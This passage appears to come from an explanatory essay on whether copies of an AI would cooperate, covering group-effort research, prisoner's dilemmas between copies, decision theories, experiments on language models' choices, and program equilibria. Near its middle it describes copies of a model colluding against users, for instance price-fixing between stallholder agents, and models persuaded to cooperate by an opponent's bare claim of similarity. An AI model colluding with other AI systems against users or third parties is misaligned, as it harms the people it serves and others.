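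The split depends on the task. Latané and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Ingham and colleagues, in which blindfolded people pulled a rope alone, believing others were helping. With two or more imaginary helpers, they pulled at 85% of their solo strength. People in real groups of six pulled at 78%, so most of the loss came from reduced effort.

Latané and colleagues offer one explanation that matches the partners' problem. If n people share the credit for the noise, each gets only one nth of the credit for their own contribution. Yet students who believed they were in groups of six kept up 74% of their effort, whereas six of Holmström's partners would each drop to a sixth. The comparison is loose because the students were not dividing profits, but it suggests that people free-ride less than pure self-interest would imply. According to FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*,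 how much they free-ride depends on, among other things, the importance of the task, the cohesion of the group and whether others can identify each person's contribution. In a small, close-knit team, copies might therefore gain less from a shared goal than the theory predicts.

Latané and colleagues also compare collective farming in the Soviet Union and Israel. Soviet peasants' private plots took up less than 1% of the farmland but produced 21% of the value of farm output, which suggests that the peasants worked much less hard on the collective fields. But in 1963, Israeli kibbutzim had yields per cow 21% higher than the country's other herds. The farms differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of effort, but the kibbutzim are a reason to doubt that collective work must lead to shirking.

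### Facts that only one member knows

The shouting students all knew what to do, but members of an organisation often know different things. A good decision then depends on someone combining what they know.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A's full profile had eight good points, four bad and four neutral. B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. In some groups, every member read all three full profiles. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each member. The four members together still had the complete profile. In some of these groups, every member also read all of B's good points and only one of the bad ones. In the rest, half the members read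 material that favoured B and half read material that favoured C.

Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups where the facts were scattered among members, only 18% did, although the experimenters had warned everyone that other members might have different information. In the groups where everyone's material favoured B, support for B rose during discussion from 61% of members to 75%.

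Stasser and Titus explain this partly by how likely a fact is to come up. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact that only one member knows then comes up with probability 0.3, while a fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76. Discussion therefore tends to go over facts everyone has already taken into account. Stasser and Titus also expect members to recall facts that support the candidate they already prefer, and to feel they ought to argue for their own choice.

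Groups can neglect the facts that matter. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more of the discussion on facts that everyone had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

Stasser and Titus's experiment was not designed to give the students a stake in any candidate, so conflicts of interest probably explain little of the failure. But the students had to work from memory, because the experimenters collected the written profiles before the discussion. Four copies of an AI could send each other everything they had read. This would solve the presidential task, but not a task in which each copy holds more material than the others can process. Each copy would then have to choose what to pass on without knowing exactly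 what the others lacked.

More intelligent members would presumably select better, but intelligence is not the main thing that makes a human group effective. AI Impacts describes a 2010 study in which groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, negotiated and played checkers. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and their success was related more to how well the members coordinated than to their average or highest intelligence. This result may not carry over to a superintelligence, which would differ from the people in such studies far more than they differ from one another.

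### How organisations manage anyway

*Firms Exist to Solve Problems* (Essential Scholars, 2023) quotes a passage in which Alchian and Demsetz argue that an employer has no special authority over workers. An employer can fire a worker or sue her, just as a shopper can stop buying from a grocer or sue him over faulty goods. Coase, by contrast, describes managers who direct work by giving orders. Alchian and Demsetz may be right that a threat backs these orders, but the orders also tell people who should do what. Copies with a shared goal could do without the threat, but they would still need those instructions.

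A customer's threat to take their business elsewhere deters cheating without a court as long as both sides expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose a supplier could save 100 by delivering faulty parts to a customer who brings him a profit of 20 a month. If he would otherwise have kept the customer for another year, cheating costs him 240. The threat is stronger if other customers hear about the faulty parts, which is why a reputation is valuable. It fails if the supplier is about to close down, and the customer then has to rely on the courts.

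Hierarchy and audit also help control agency problems inside an organisation. Fama and Jensen (1983) argue that organisations as different as partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits control these problems by separating the job of proposing and carrying out decisions from the job of approving and monitoring them. For example, a manager who wants a new factory has to persuade a board, and an auditor later checks what the factory cost.

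Employers can also try to align aims through pay, but Holmström explains in his Nobel lecture why this is harder than it looks. Employers measure performance imperfectly, so a saleswoman may lose her bonus because demand fell, even though she worked hard. Most people dislike this risk, so the employer has to pay them more to accept it. An additional measure helps only if it reveals more about what the employee did. A colleague's sales may help, because they show whether the whole market was weak. But ranking colleagues against each other gives them less reason to help one another.

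Strong incentives can also reward the wrong thing. Holmström gives the example of the bank Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. After 25 years of work on incentives, he concludes that firms should typically avoid strong financial incentives and that attempts to bring the market inside the firm are generally misguided. As a young man, he had recommended an internal market to the company Ahlstrom, a proposal he calls a failure.

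### What disagreement is good for

Boards and auditors are useful only if they sometimes say no, because disagreement can expose mistakes. In Shaw's 1932 experiment, for example, group members rejected each other's wrong suggestions more often than their own.

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to bring a similar benefit, with groups that started out divided between B and C searching more widely and discovering the merits of A. But disagreement between these two wrong answers did not help. Of the divided groups, 12% chose A, compared with 24% of the groups whose material all favoured B, and the difference was not statistically significant. In all seven groups that chose A despite the scattered facts, at least two members had preferred it from the start, so early support for the right answer apparently helped.

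Other research is more favourable to disagreement. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, drawing on a 2004 review, reports that groups whose members disagree are more likely to share what only one of them knows. People are also more likely to mention such facts if told to recall what they know before the meeting. Copies could easily do this too. They might also disagree usefully if they had read different material, but otherwise they would usually start with the same opinion.

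Members who disagree may also refuse to carry out a bad order. Suppose a chief executive orders a fraud that requires ten employees, each of whom has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten comply is about 35% (0.9¹⁰) if they decide independently, but 90% if they are copies that always decide alike. The real difference is probably smaller, because human employees have the same boss and may fear the same punishment, so they do not decide independently.

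Employees who can block a fraud by refusing to take part can also block a good plan that they have misunderstood. If we judge cooperation only by how well the group achieves its aims, a refusal that stops a profitable fraud counts as a failure, even though it may be the most valuable thing any employee does for the people the fraud would have harmed.

### Which losses a shared goal would remove

If all the members of an organisation had a shared goal, some of its losses would disappear, and others would not.

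| Source of loss | With a shared goal |
|---|---|
| Members work less because others share the gain | Disappears |
| Managers spend the company's money on themselves | Disappears |
| Factories shade their figures to win funds | Disappears |
| Parties haggle over terms and guard against cheating | Disappears, but they still have to work out who does what |
| The organisation pays for monitoring, audit and separate approval | Shrinks to what it takes to catch honest mistakes |
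| Members' efforts clash in timing or direction | Remains |
| Nobody knows where a resource would do the most good | Remains |
| Managers cannot attend to everything in a large organisation | Remains |
| Facts that one member knows go unmentioned | Mostly remains |
| Everyone overlooks the same mistake | Remains, and may be worse among copies |

The research does not give a single figure for how much of the total loss a shared goal would prevent. Reduced effort explained most of the loss in rope-pulling and about half in shouting, but probably little of the failure to choose the best candidate. Organisations whose work is simple but hard to observe seem likely to gain the most from a shared goal, while those whose decisions depend on scattered knowledge seem likely to gain less.

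## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself

Holmström's ten partners treat one another's efforts as fixed and consider only what their own effort earns them. Ten copies of a self-centred AI would do just as badly if they reasoned this way. But each copy, unlike an ordinary partner, knows that the others think as it does. Philosophers disagree about whether this gives even a selfish agent a reason to cooperate. Most of their debate is about the prisoner's dilemma, so it applies to AI copies only if the copies' goals put them in one.

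### When the dilemma disappears

Suppose two copies of an AI each run a vaccine factory. Each can cooperate by lending the other some equipment, or defect by keeping it. The numbers in the standard payoff table are the millions of doses that each factory then delivers. Both copies want as many people as possible to get a dose, from either factory, so each cares about the total, which is 6 million if both lend, 5 million if only one does and 2 million if neither does.

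If the other copy lends its equipment, lending brings the total to 6 and keeping brings it to 5. If the other copy keeps its equipment, lending brings the total to 5 and keeping brings it to 2. Lending is better in both cases, so it strictly dominates and no dilemma remains. Neither copy has to trust the other or predict what it will do, and followers of all the main decision theories would lend.

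In a prisoner's dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, each player most prefers to defect while the other cooperates. Copies that judge outcomes by the total rank mutual cooperation first, so they are playing a different game, even though the table of doses is the same. The online essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly argues that a table of money leaves out part of what a person with an impulse toward altruism, honour or fairness cares about, so she may not face a dilemma at all.

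A copy might also care about the other copy, but less than about itself. Let w be the weight it gives the other's payoff, where 0 means indifference and 1 means equal concern. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when w is above 2/3. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so cooperating is better when w is above 1/4.

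| Weight on the other's payoff | Best choice if the other cooperates | Best choice if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Defect | Defect |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Above 2/3 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

In the middle range, each copy wants to do the opposite of what the other does, and copies in identical positions have no obvious way to decide which one cooperates. Moderate affection between copies, such as emulated people might feel, would therefore not make cooperation dominant in this game.

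If the copies have fully self-centred goals, such as "that my factory delivers the most it can", the original dilemma returns. The payoffs are again 3, 0, 5 and 1, and each copy has the same reason to defect. Perfect similarity does not remove this conflict of interest, but it may give the copies another reason to cooperate, depending on how they should reason about each other's choices.

### Reasoning that runs the same way in every head

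The writer and cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that it does. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives a simplified version of his example. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply with C or D without talking to each other. A person who sends C adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and a person who sends D adds $5 to her own. Each cares only about her own bank balance.

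Sending D always earns a participant $5 more, whatever the others do. But if all twenty send D they get $5 each, and if all send C they get $38 each. According to the letter, Hofstadter chose the participants because they think alike about such odd problems. A participant who notices this can expect most of the others to reach the same conclusion she does. She then has only two likely outcomes to compare, $38 and $5, and she sends C.

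Hofstadter called this superrationality. He compared the participants to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it, so all who do it correctly get 39. If good reasoning leads to sending C, all good reasoners will send C, without telepathy or strange forms of causation. Hofstadter relied on the participants' common rationality, but Oesterheld prefers to rely on the similarity of their thinking, because in real life there is rarely an authority who can certify that everyone is rational. Copies of an AI would have direct evidence of similarity, since they started with the same program.

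Oesterheld explains why a participant cannot do even better by making an exception for himself. Someone named Dennis might decide that the rational rule is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", which would earn him $43 if everyone followed it. But the others have no reason to favour Dennis, and anyone who reasons as he does will make an exception for herself instead, so they all end up defecting. Self-centred copies would face the same obstacle, because a copy that looks for an excuse to exploit the others should expect them to be looking for one too.

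### Three decision theories

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations, but they cannot communicate.

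A follower of causal decision theory asks which act would cause the best outcome. Nothing she does can affect her twin's choice. Whatever her twin does, defecting earns her an extra $1,000, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000.

A follower of evidential decision theory chooses the act that would be the strongest evidence of a good outcome. If she cooperates, her twin almost certainly does too, so she cooperates and gets $1,000,000.

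Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal is functional decision theory, in which a decision is the output of a mathematical function of the agent's beliefs and goals. The agent asks which output would have the best results. Since her twin computes the same function, she considers only the cases where both cooperate or both defect. She cooperates because mutual cooperation is better for her, not because her choice would be good news.

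The last two theories agree about twins but differ elsewhere, as Yudkowsky and Soares show with two other problems. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box.

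In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. The agent enjoys smoking and doesn't know whether she has the lesion. On the usual reading of evidential decision theory, she avoids smoking because it would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though avoiding it cannot protect her.

| Theory | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
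|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Defect | Take both boxes | Smoke |
| Evidential | Cooperate | Take only the opaque box | Don't smoke |
| Functional | Cooperate | Take only the opaque box | Smoke |

Followers of functional decision theory treat the predictor and the lesion differently because only the predictor works out what the agent will decide. To predict well, the predictor must have something like a copy of the agent's reasoning in mind. A lesion contains no such copy, so what the agent learns from her own decision gives her no reason to avoid smoking.

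The philosopher David Lewis had already connected Newcomb's problem with the prisoner's dilemma in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). He imagines two prisoners who may each take $1,000. If a prisoner declines it, his partner receives $1,000,000. Each prisoner therefore gets the million if and only if the other declines the thousand, and nothing he does can affect that. This is Newcomb's problem with the partner's choice in place of the prediction. The prediction need not come before the choice, or even be a belief in anyone's mind, because one way to predict what a person will do is to put a replica of him in the same situation and watch. Lewis mentions that the replica could be made of atoms, beads on an abacus or "a pattern of bits in a computer".

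### How alike the copies have to be

Lewis also noticed that the replica need not be a good one. An evidential decision theorist would cooperate if the two were likely enough to choose alike, and the payoffs determine how likely is enough.

Let p be the probability that the other copy's choice matches mine, whichever choice I make. In the standard table, if I cooperate, I get 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so I can expect 3p. If I defect, I get 1 with probability p and 5 otherwise, so I can expect p + 5(1 − p), which is 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better when 3p exceeds 5 − 4p, which happens when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. With Lewis's sums of money, p only has to exceed 50.05%, because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

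This calculation assumes that a copy which doesn't match me does the opposite of what I do. It may be more natural to assume that it defects whatever I choose. If q is the probability that the copy follows the same reasoning as I do, then cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 1, so I should cooperate when q is above 1/3.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of the second kind. The payoffs are 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for the lone defector and 0 for the lone cooperator. The table compares the thresholds.

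| Payoffs | A copy that doesn't match me does the opposite | A copy that doesn't follow my reasoning defects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard table | 71% | 33% |
| Kundu and colleagues' game | 75% | 50% |
| Lewis's dollars | 50.05% | 0.1% |

An evidential reasoner therefore needs to know both how similar the other copy is and what that copy would do if their reasoning diverged. If their choices are entirely independent, however, no prisoner's dilemma payoffs can justify cooperation, because the reasoner's choice then carries no information about the other copy's.

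Language models choose their words partly at random, which complicates the argument. Suppose that two copies each cooperate with probability c, and that their random draws are independent. The average payoff for each is then 1 + 3c − c², which is 1 when c is 0, 2.89 when c is 0.9 and 3 when c is 1. Occasional defections would therefore lower the average payoff only slightly. But a copy that already knew c could learn nothing more about the other's draw from its own. The argument for cooperating applies to the reasoning that sets c for both copies, and only until that reasoning is finished.

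### How divergence weakens the argument

Two copies that have received different information or training are less likely to choose alike. How much less depends on whether the differences affect their reasoning about the choice. Copies that differ only in ways that don't affect this reasoning would still almost always decide alike. Oesterheld's examples of such differences include a forgotten childhood memory, more skill at basketball, and a letter printed in Arial instead of Times New Roman.

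Other differences matter a great deal. Oesterheld's general rule is that if I do something only for a certain reason, I learn nothing from it about agents who don't know or care about that reason. If I cooperate because of superrationality, for example, I learn nothing about what people who laugh at superrationality will do. A copy that has spent a year designing engines may still reason about the prisoner's dilemma as the original did. A copy that has spent the year in hard bargaining with suppliers may have learned to distrust anyone who offers to cooperate, which would make its choice much less certain to match the original's.

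A simple model shows how far the copies can diverge before the argument fails. Suppose there is a probability d that the other copy has changed in a way that affects this choice, and that a changed copy is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The probability p that the two choices match is then 1 − d/2. With the standard payoffs, a self-centred copy has an evidential reason to cooperate if p is above 5/7, which means d is below 4/7. It could therefore think the other copy more likely than not to have changed and still have that reason. The margin shrinks as the temptation to defect grows. If the lone defector got 5.9 instead of 5, p would have to be above about 75%, and d below about 51%.

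Exact copies may be rare in practice. According to Kundu and colleagues, two agents built on language models would need the same base model, the same quantization (the rounding of its parameters to save memory), the same surrounding software and the same instructions. Agents in a swarm usually have different tasks, so their instructions differ.

The problem gets harder as the group grows. Kundu and colleagues prove that if every pair of agents in a symmetric game has similarity b, then n agents in equilibrium fall short of their best common choice by at most a fraction 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the range of possible payoffs. At 95% similarity, this limit is 5% of the range for two agents and over 99% for a hundred, so the theorem guarantees the larger group almost nothing. The hundred agents might still cooperate, since the bound is a worst case and in some games much lower similarity is enough.

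Some people think their decisions correlate only with those of very close copies of themselves. Oesterheld considers this as an objection to his proposal that people should cooperate with similar reasoners in distant parts of the universe. If it were true, he says, this kind of cooperation would have little use, because close copies would mostly share one another's values anyway. He doubts that it is true, since agents with very different goals can use the same decision theory and so reason alike about whether to cooperate. That seems right for agents who decide by abstract argument, but less convincing for agents who decide by habit or from experience. The objection is also weaker for copies with self-centred goals, because even the closest copies would want different things and so would have a use for superrationality.

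Oesterheld would not expect his own decision to determine what other people do, even if he received Hofstadter's letter. He thinks the conditions for superrationality are usually absent on Earth. Copies of an AI might be the main exception.

Knowledge of the other's choice can destroy the correlation even between copies that haven't diverged. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has learned to predict the replies to Hofstadter's letters. The postal worker tells a participant who was about to cooperate that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The participant's own choice now gives her no further evidence about the others, so she defects instead. The postal worker tells everyone something similar, and almost everyone defects. A participant who knew that all the others had cooperated would also have a reason to defect, because she would gain $5 by doing so. Two copies that could watch each other's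 moves might therefore cooperate less than two that could not.

Oesterheld's remedy is for agents to do what they would have committed to before they heard the news. Decision theories with this feature are called updateless. An updateless participant would ignore the postal worker, and if enough others did the same, the prediction of mass defection would be false.

### The causal theorist's objection

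Lewis accepts that people who decline the thousand will probably get their million, but he still recommends taking the thousand, no matter how alike the two prisoners are or how certain they are of deciding alike. Each prisoner's million depends entirely on the other's choice, so taking the thousand leaves a prisoner a thousand richer whatever the other does. On this view, a prisoner who declines the thousand because declining would be a good sign confuses evidence of a good outcome with a way to bring it about.

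Many philosophers agree. Oesterheld cites a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, published in 2014, in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

The obvious objection is that causal reasoners end up poorer. Defenders of causal decision theory answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and that rational people can't be blamed for being in a situation that punishes them. One can invent a problem to reward any rule. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who pays only those who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would take this as a reason to choose alphabetically. But they point out that this predictor pays people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor, like a twin, responds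 only to what they decide, so anyone who predictably leaves the thousand gets the million, whatever her method.

The philosopher John Leslie (1991) imagines a universe whose two halves are exactly alike. If he wants to kill a bird in the other half, he says, he need only throw a stone at the matching bird in his own half, because his double must throw one too. He calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks that, although it isn't causation, it is just as good for making sure that something gets done. He complains that Lewis saw most of this but refused to accept the conclusion.

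Lewis could accept everything Leslie says about the birds and keep his view, since he already allows for complete certainty that the two will act alike. They disagree about what counts as a reason for acting, and no experiment will settle that. But the causal theorist's comparison looks odd when the players are exact copies that decide deterministically. She defects because, if her copy's choice stays the same, she does better by defecting than by cooperating. One of those two options requires the copies to choose differently, which is impossible.

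A causal reasoner also has reason, by her own standards, to make her copies cooperate if she can act before she is copied. Oesterheld imagines a being called Omega who tells you that it will copy you tonight and that you will play the donation game against the copies tomorrow. Omega leaves you a book on how to commit yourself to any action by self-hypnosis. If you do nothing, you and your copies will all reason causally and defect. If you commit to cooperating today, your copies will inherit the commitment, and it will cause all of you to cooperate. A selfish causal reasoner should therefore read the book and make the commitment.

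This matters more for AI than the philosophical dispute does, because an AI that expected to be copied, or the developer about to copy it, might be able to make such a change. It doesn't help copies that already exist, since none of them can still cause the others' choices. The commitment would also have to survive any later divergence between the copies.

### What a language model's goal attaches to

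An AI's goal may concern a particular agent, everything that runs on the same parameters, or a task a user has set. Researchers have proposed at least six ways to draw the boundary of an AI "self", but the relevant question in the prisoner's dilemma is whose payoff each copy tries to increase.

| What the goal attaches to | Payoff that each copy counts | Do the copies face the dilemma? |
|---|---|---|
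| This agent | Its own | Yes |
| All agents with the same parameters | The total | No |
| A task that both copies do for one user | The total | No |
| Tasks for two rival users | Its own user's | Yes |

The last case can arise even if the AI is not selfish. If two companies use copies of the same model to negotiate with each other, each copy may be perfectly loyal to its company and indifferent to its own fate, but the copies will still rank the outcomes differently because the companies do. Kundu and colleagues expect such encounters to be common, since many users choose among the few most capable models.

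Cooperation between the copies may not be welcome here either. Suppose two stallholders let copies of one model set their prices. The copies cooperate by holding the price and defect by cutting it, so their cooperation makes customers pay more. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties.

There is little evidence about what current models identify with when nobody tells them. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper by Za, Panos and Cuheln, who found that models' cooperation depended on whether they expected the other player to reason as they did, not on whether it was the same model. That result would fit superrationality better than loyalty to everything with the same parameters.

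Kundu and colleagues' analysis of the models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. The models mentioned their own payoff in every setting and seldom mentioned the total. As the stated similarity rose, superrational arguments became more common, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning texts in some conditions. But each model had instructions to maximise its own points, so its reasoning can't show what goal it would have pursued without them.

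### Which theory current models follow

The simplest test is to ask models which decision theory they prefer. The forum post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 answers out of 100. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, analysed 5,760 answers from language models and found that 84% on average supported evidential decision theory. The models also scored 93.8% on questions about the evidential theory but only 48.7% on questions about the causal one, so they may have favoured the theory they found easier to apply.

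The choice a model endorses in one problem may not carry over to another. In *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, the blogger jacktlab found that all the models in an informal test took only the opaque box. Pilot results suggested that they were less willing to cooperate with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma, although Lewis showed that it has the same structure as Newcomb's problem.

DTBench is a more systematic test. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built it from 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them by Oesterheld. As Epoch AI explains, 407 have correct answers and measure how well a model understands problems like Newcomb's, while the other 130 measure which choice or theory it favours. According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 found that more capable models tended to be more favourable to evidential decision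 theory. If that trend continued, it would give some support to the idea that a superintelligence would cooperate with its copies, but the models all learned from similar human writing.

Answers to the attitude questions can also have other causes. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the documentation for that model, discusses a question about whether an assistant must warn Alice, a programmer whose machine learning program will make an AI behave more as causal decision theory prescribes. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as the causal answer, but it might have thought the warning was unnecessary for reasons unrelated to decision theory.

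Kundu and colleagues tested choices instead of opinions. They told nine models that the other player's decision-making was X% similar to their own, with X running from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and asked each model ten times at every level. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, all the models except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine never cooperated at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, as a causal reasoner would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, but never at 100%, a pattern that none of the three theories would explain.

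The six models seem to have weighed the payoffs against the chance of a match, rather than merely responding to a friendly word. When the experimenters added 3 points to a player's payoff whenever the other cooperated, the threshold for cooperation in their mathematical model fell from 50% to 20%. Three models that had cooperated only at high similarity now almost always cooperated once similarity reached somewhere between 10% and 30%.

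In a further experiment, Kundu and colleagues told five models that the similarity score came from random coin tosses or die rolls, which have no bearing on how anyone makes decisions. Only two recognised that such a score was worthless, and even those two sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. The models also had much more difficulty cooperating in a three-player game, although the theoretical threshold there was still 50%. A superintelligence would presumably not make the mistake about the coin tosses, but an AI that did could be persuaded to cooperate with an opponent that merely claimed to be similar.

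Training can change which theory a model follows. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 versions of the dilemma, including the one with the market stalls. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. The model produced 16 answers to each version. The researchers graded each answer by its average score against the other 15, and the training made above-average answers more likely.

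If eight of the 16 answers cooperate, a cooperating answer scores −1/15 on average and a defecting one 16/15, while the group averages 1/2. The training therefore favours defection, although a model that always cooperated would score twice the group's average. The training stops favouring defection only when all 16 answers make the same choice. After 70 rounds of training, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to answer that causal decision theory is correct. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, it answered yes 18 times out of 20, compared with none before the training.

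The researchers stress that they chose a very simple setting to make the effect easy to produce, and that they don't know how large it would be in the training of commercial models. Developers might be able to reverse it with further training. The effect arose because the grading gave each answer credit only for its own points. If the researchers had graded answers by the two players' combined points, cooperating would have scored better against either choice, and the same kind of training would have favoured it.

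## Promises between agents that can read each other's code

A promise alone has little effect in the prisoner's dilemma, so people back their promises with contracts, courts and reputations, which cost money and sometimes fail. Copies of an AI that want different things might have a cheaper method. Each copy is a program, so another agent could in principle read it and work out what it will do. A program that others can check this way can serve as a commitment, a way of binding one's future actions that others can rely on.

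### Programs that compare their texts

Suppose the two self-centred copies that run vaccine factories each let a short program decide for them. Each program receives the other's text as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the copies get the payoffs in the standard table. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) defines the game this way and suggests counting a program that never finishes as defecting. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed the program equilibria of such games, which are outcomes where no player could do better by submitting a different program.

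The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988) described it before Tennenholtz did. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot. CliqueBot can get its own text for the comparison because programmers know how to write programs that reproduce themselves.

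If both copies submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each copy gets 3. If one copy submits a different program, CliqueBot defects against it and that copy gets at most 1. Neither copy can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Even a causal decision theorist would accept this reasoning, because the other program reads hers before it moves.

Now suppose one programmer leaves a blank space at the end of a line. Each program compares the two texts, finds the difference and defects. Each copy gets 1 instead of 3, although both programs follow the same rule. Barasz and colleagues compare a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but someone would have to choose them in advance and make sure that each one would cooperate in return.

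Copies of a language model would have a similar problem, since copies with different tasks have different instructions. Comparing their parameters alone would show a match but wouldn't reveal those instructions.

### Proving that the other will cooperate

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. It could run the other program and copy its answer, but if both programs did this, each run would start another and neither program would ever finish.

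Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proof has to follow from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. These axioms can also be used to reason about programs, because any text can be coded as a number. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

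Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate when they meet, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This result is not obvious, because mutual defection also seems consistent with their rule. Each program could fail to find a proof because the other fails too.

By Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for any sentence P, they also prove P itself. The axioms therefore prove such a statement only for sentences they can prove anyway. This is surprising because the statement looks harmless, and one might expect the axioms to prove it for every sentence.

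The proof of the theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if S has a proof, then P is true". Suppose S has a proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, so the axioms prove that S has one. Combining this with S gives a proof of P, so P is true by the theorem's assumption about P. We have shown that if S has a proof, then P is true. This is S itself, so we have proved S from the axioms. Since S has a proof, P follows.

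To apply the theorem, let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. If A has a proof, FairBot 2 finds it and cooperates, so B is true.
2. If B has a proof, FairBot 1 finds it and cooperates, so A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
4. The axioms can prove step 3, because it follows from the texts of the two programs.
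5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove "A and B".
6. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

The argument depends only on what the programs do, so two FairBots can cooperate even if their code differs by a blank space or is written in different programming languages.

The result also depends on what each program must prove. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also examines a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two such programs defect against each other. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the argument above shows that each finds a proof that the other will defect. When the trusting program meets a version of FairBot with the same limit on its search, it cooperates and FairBot defects. Demanding proof before cooperating therefore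 gives better results here than cooperating by default.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although a self-centred player could safely defect and get 5. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take advantage of this. Before cooperating, PrudentBot requires a second proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and no program can exploit it. However, the second proof requires slightly stronger axioms than Peano arithmetic. Proving that FairBot would defect against a constant defector requires proving that no proof of the defector's cooperation exists, which Peano arithmetic cannot do without assuming its own consistency.

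### Agents with limited computing time

The original FairBot may have to search through infinitely many proofs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch analysed a version that stops after checking all proofs up to some length k. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that two such programs cooperate once k is large enough, even though each search seems to depend on the other succeeding first. If k is too small to complete any proof, both programs defect.

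*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, lists the size of k as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues have used Lean, a system for verifying mathematical proofs by computer, to check many results about such programs. But they worked out what the programs would do without running them, because the proof searches would take too long. A superintelligence might find the proofs faster, but nobody has shown that it could do so for programs as complicated as itself.

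Programs can also cooperate by simulating each other, provided the chain of simulations must eventually end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a program that Oesterheld proposed in 2019. With a small probability, say 10%, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other program and does whatever that program does in the simulation.

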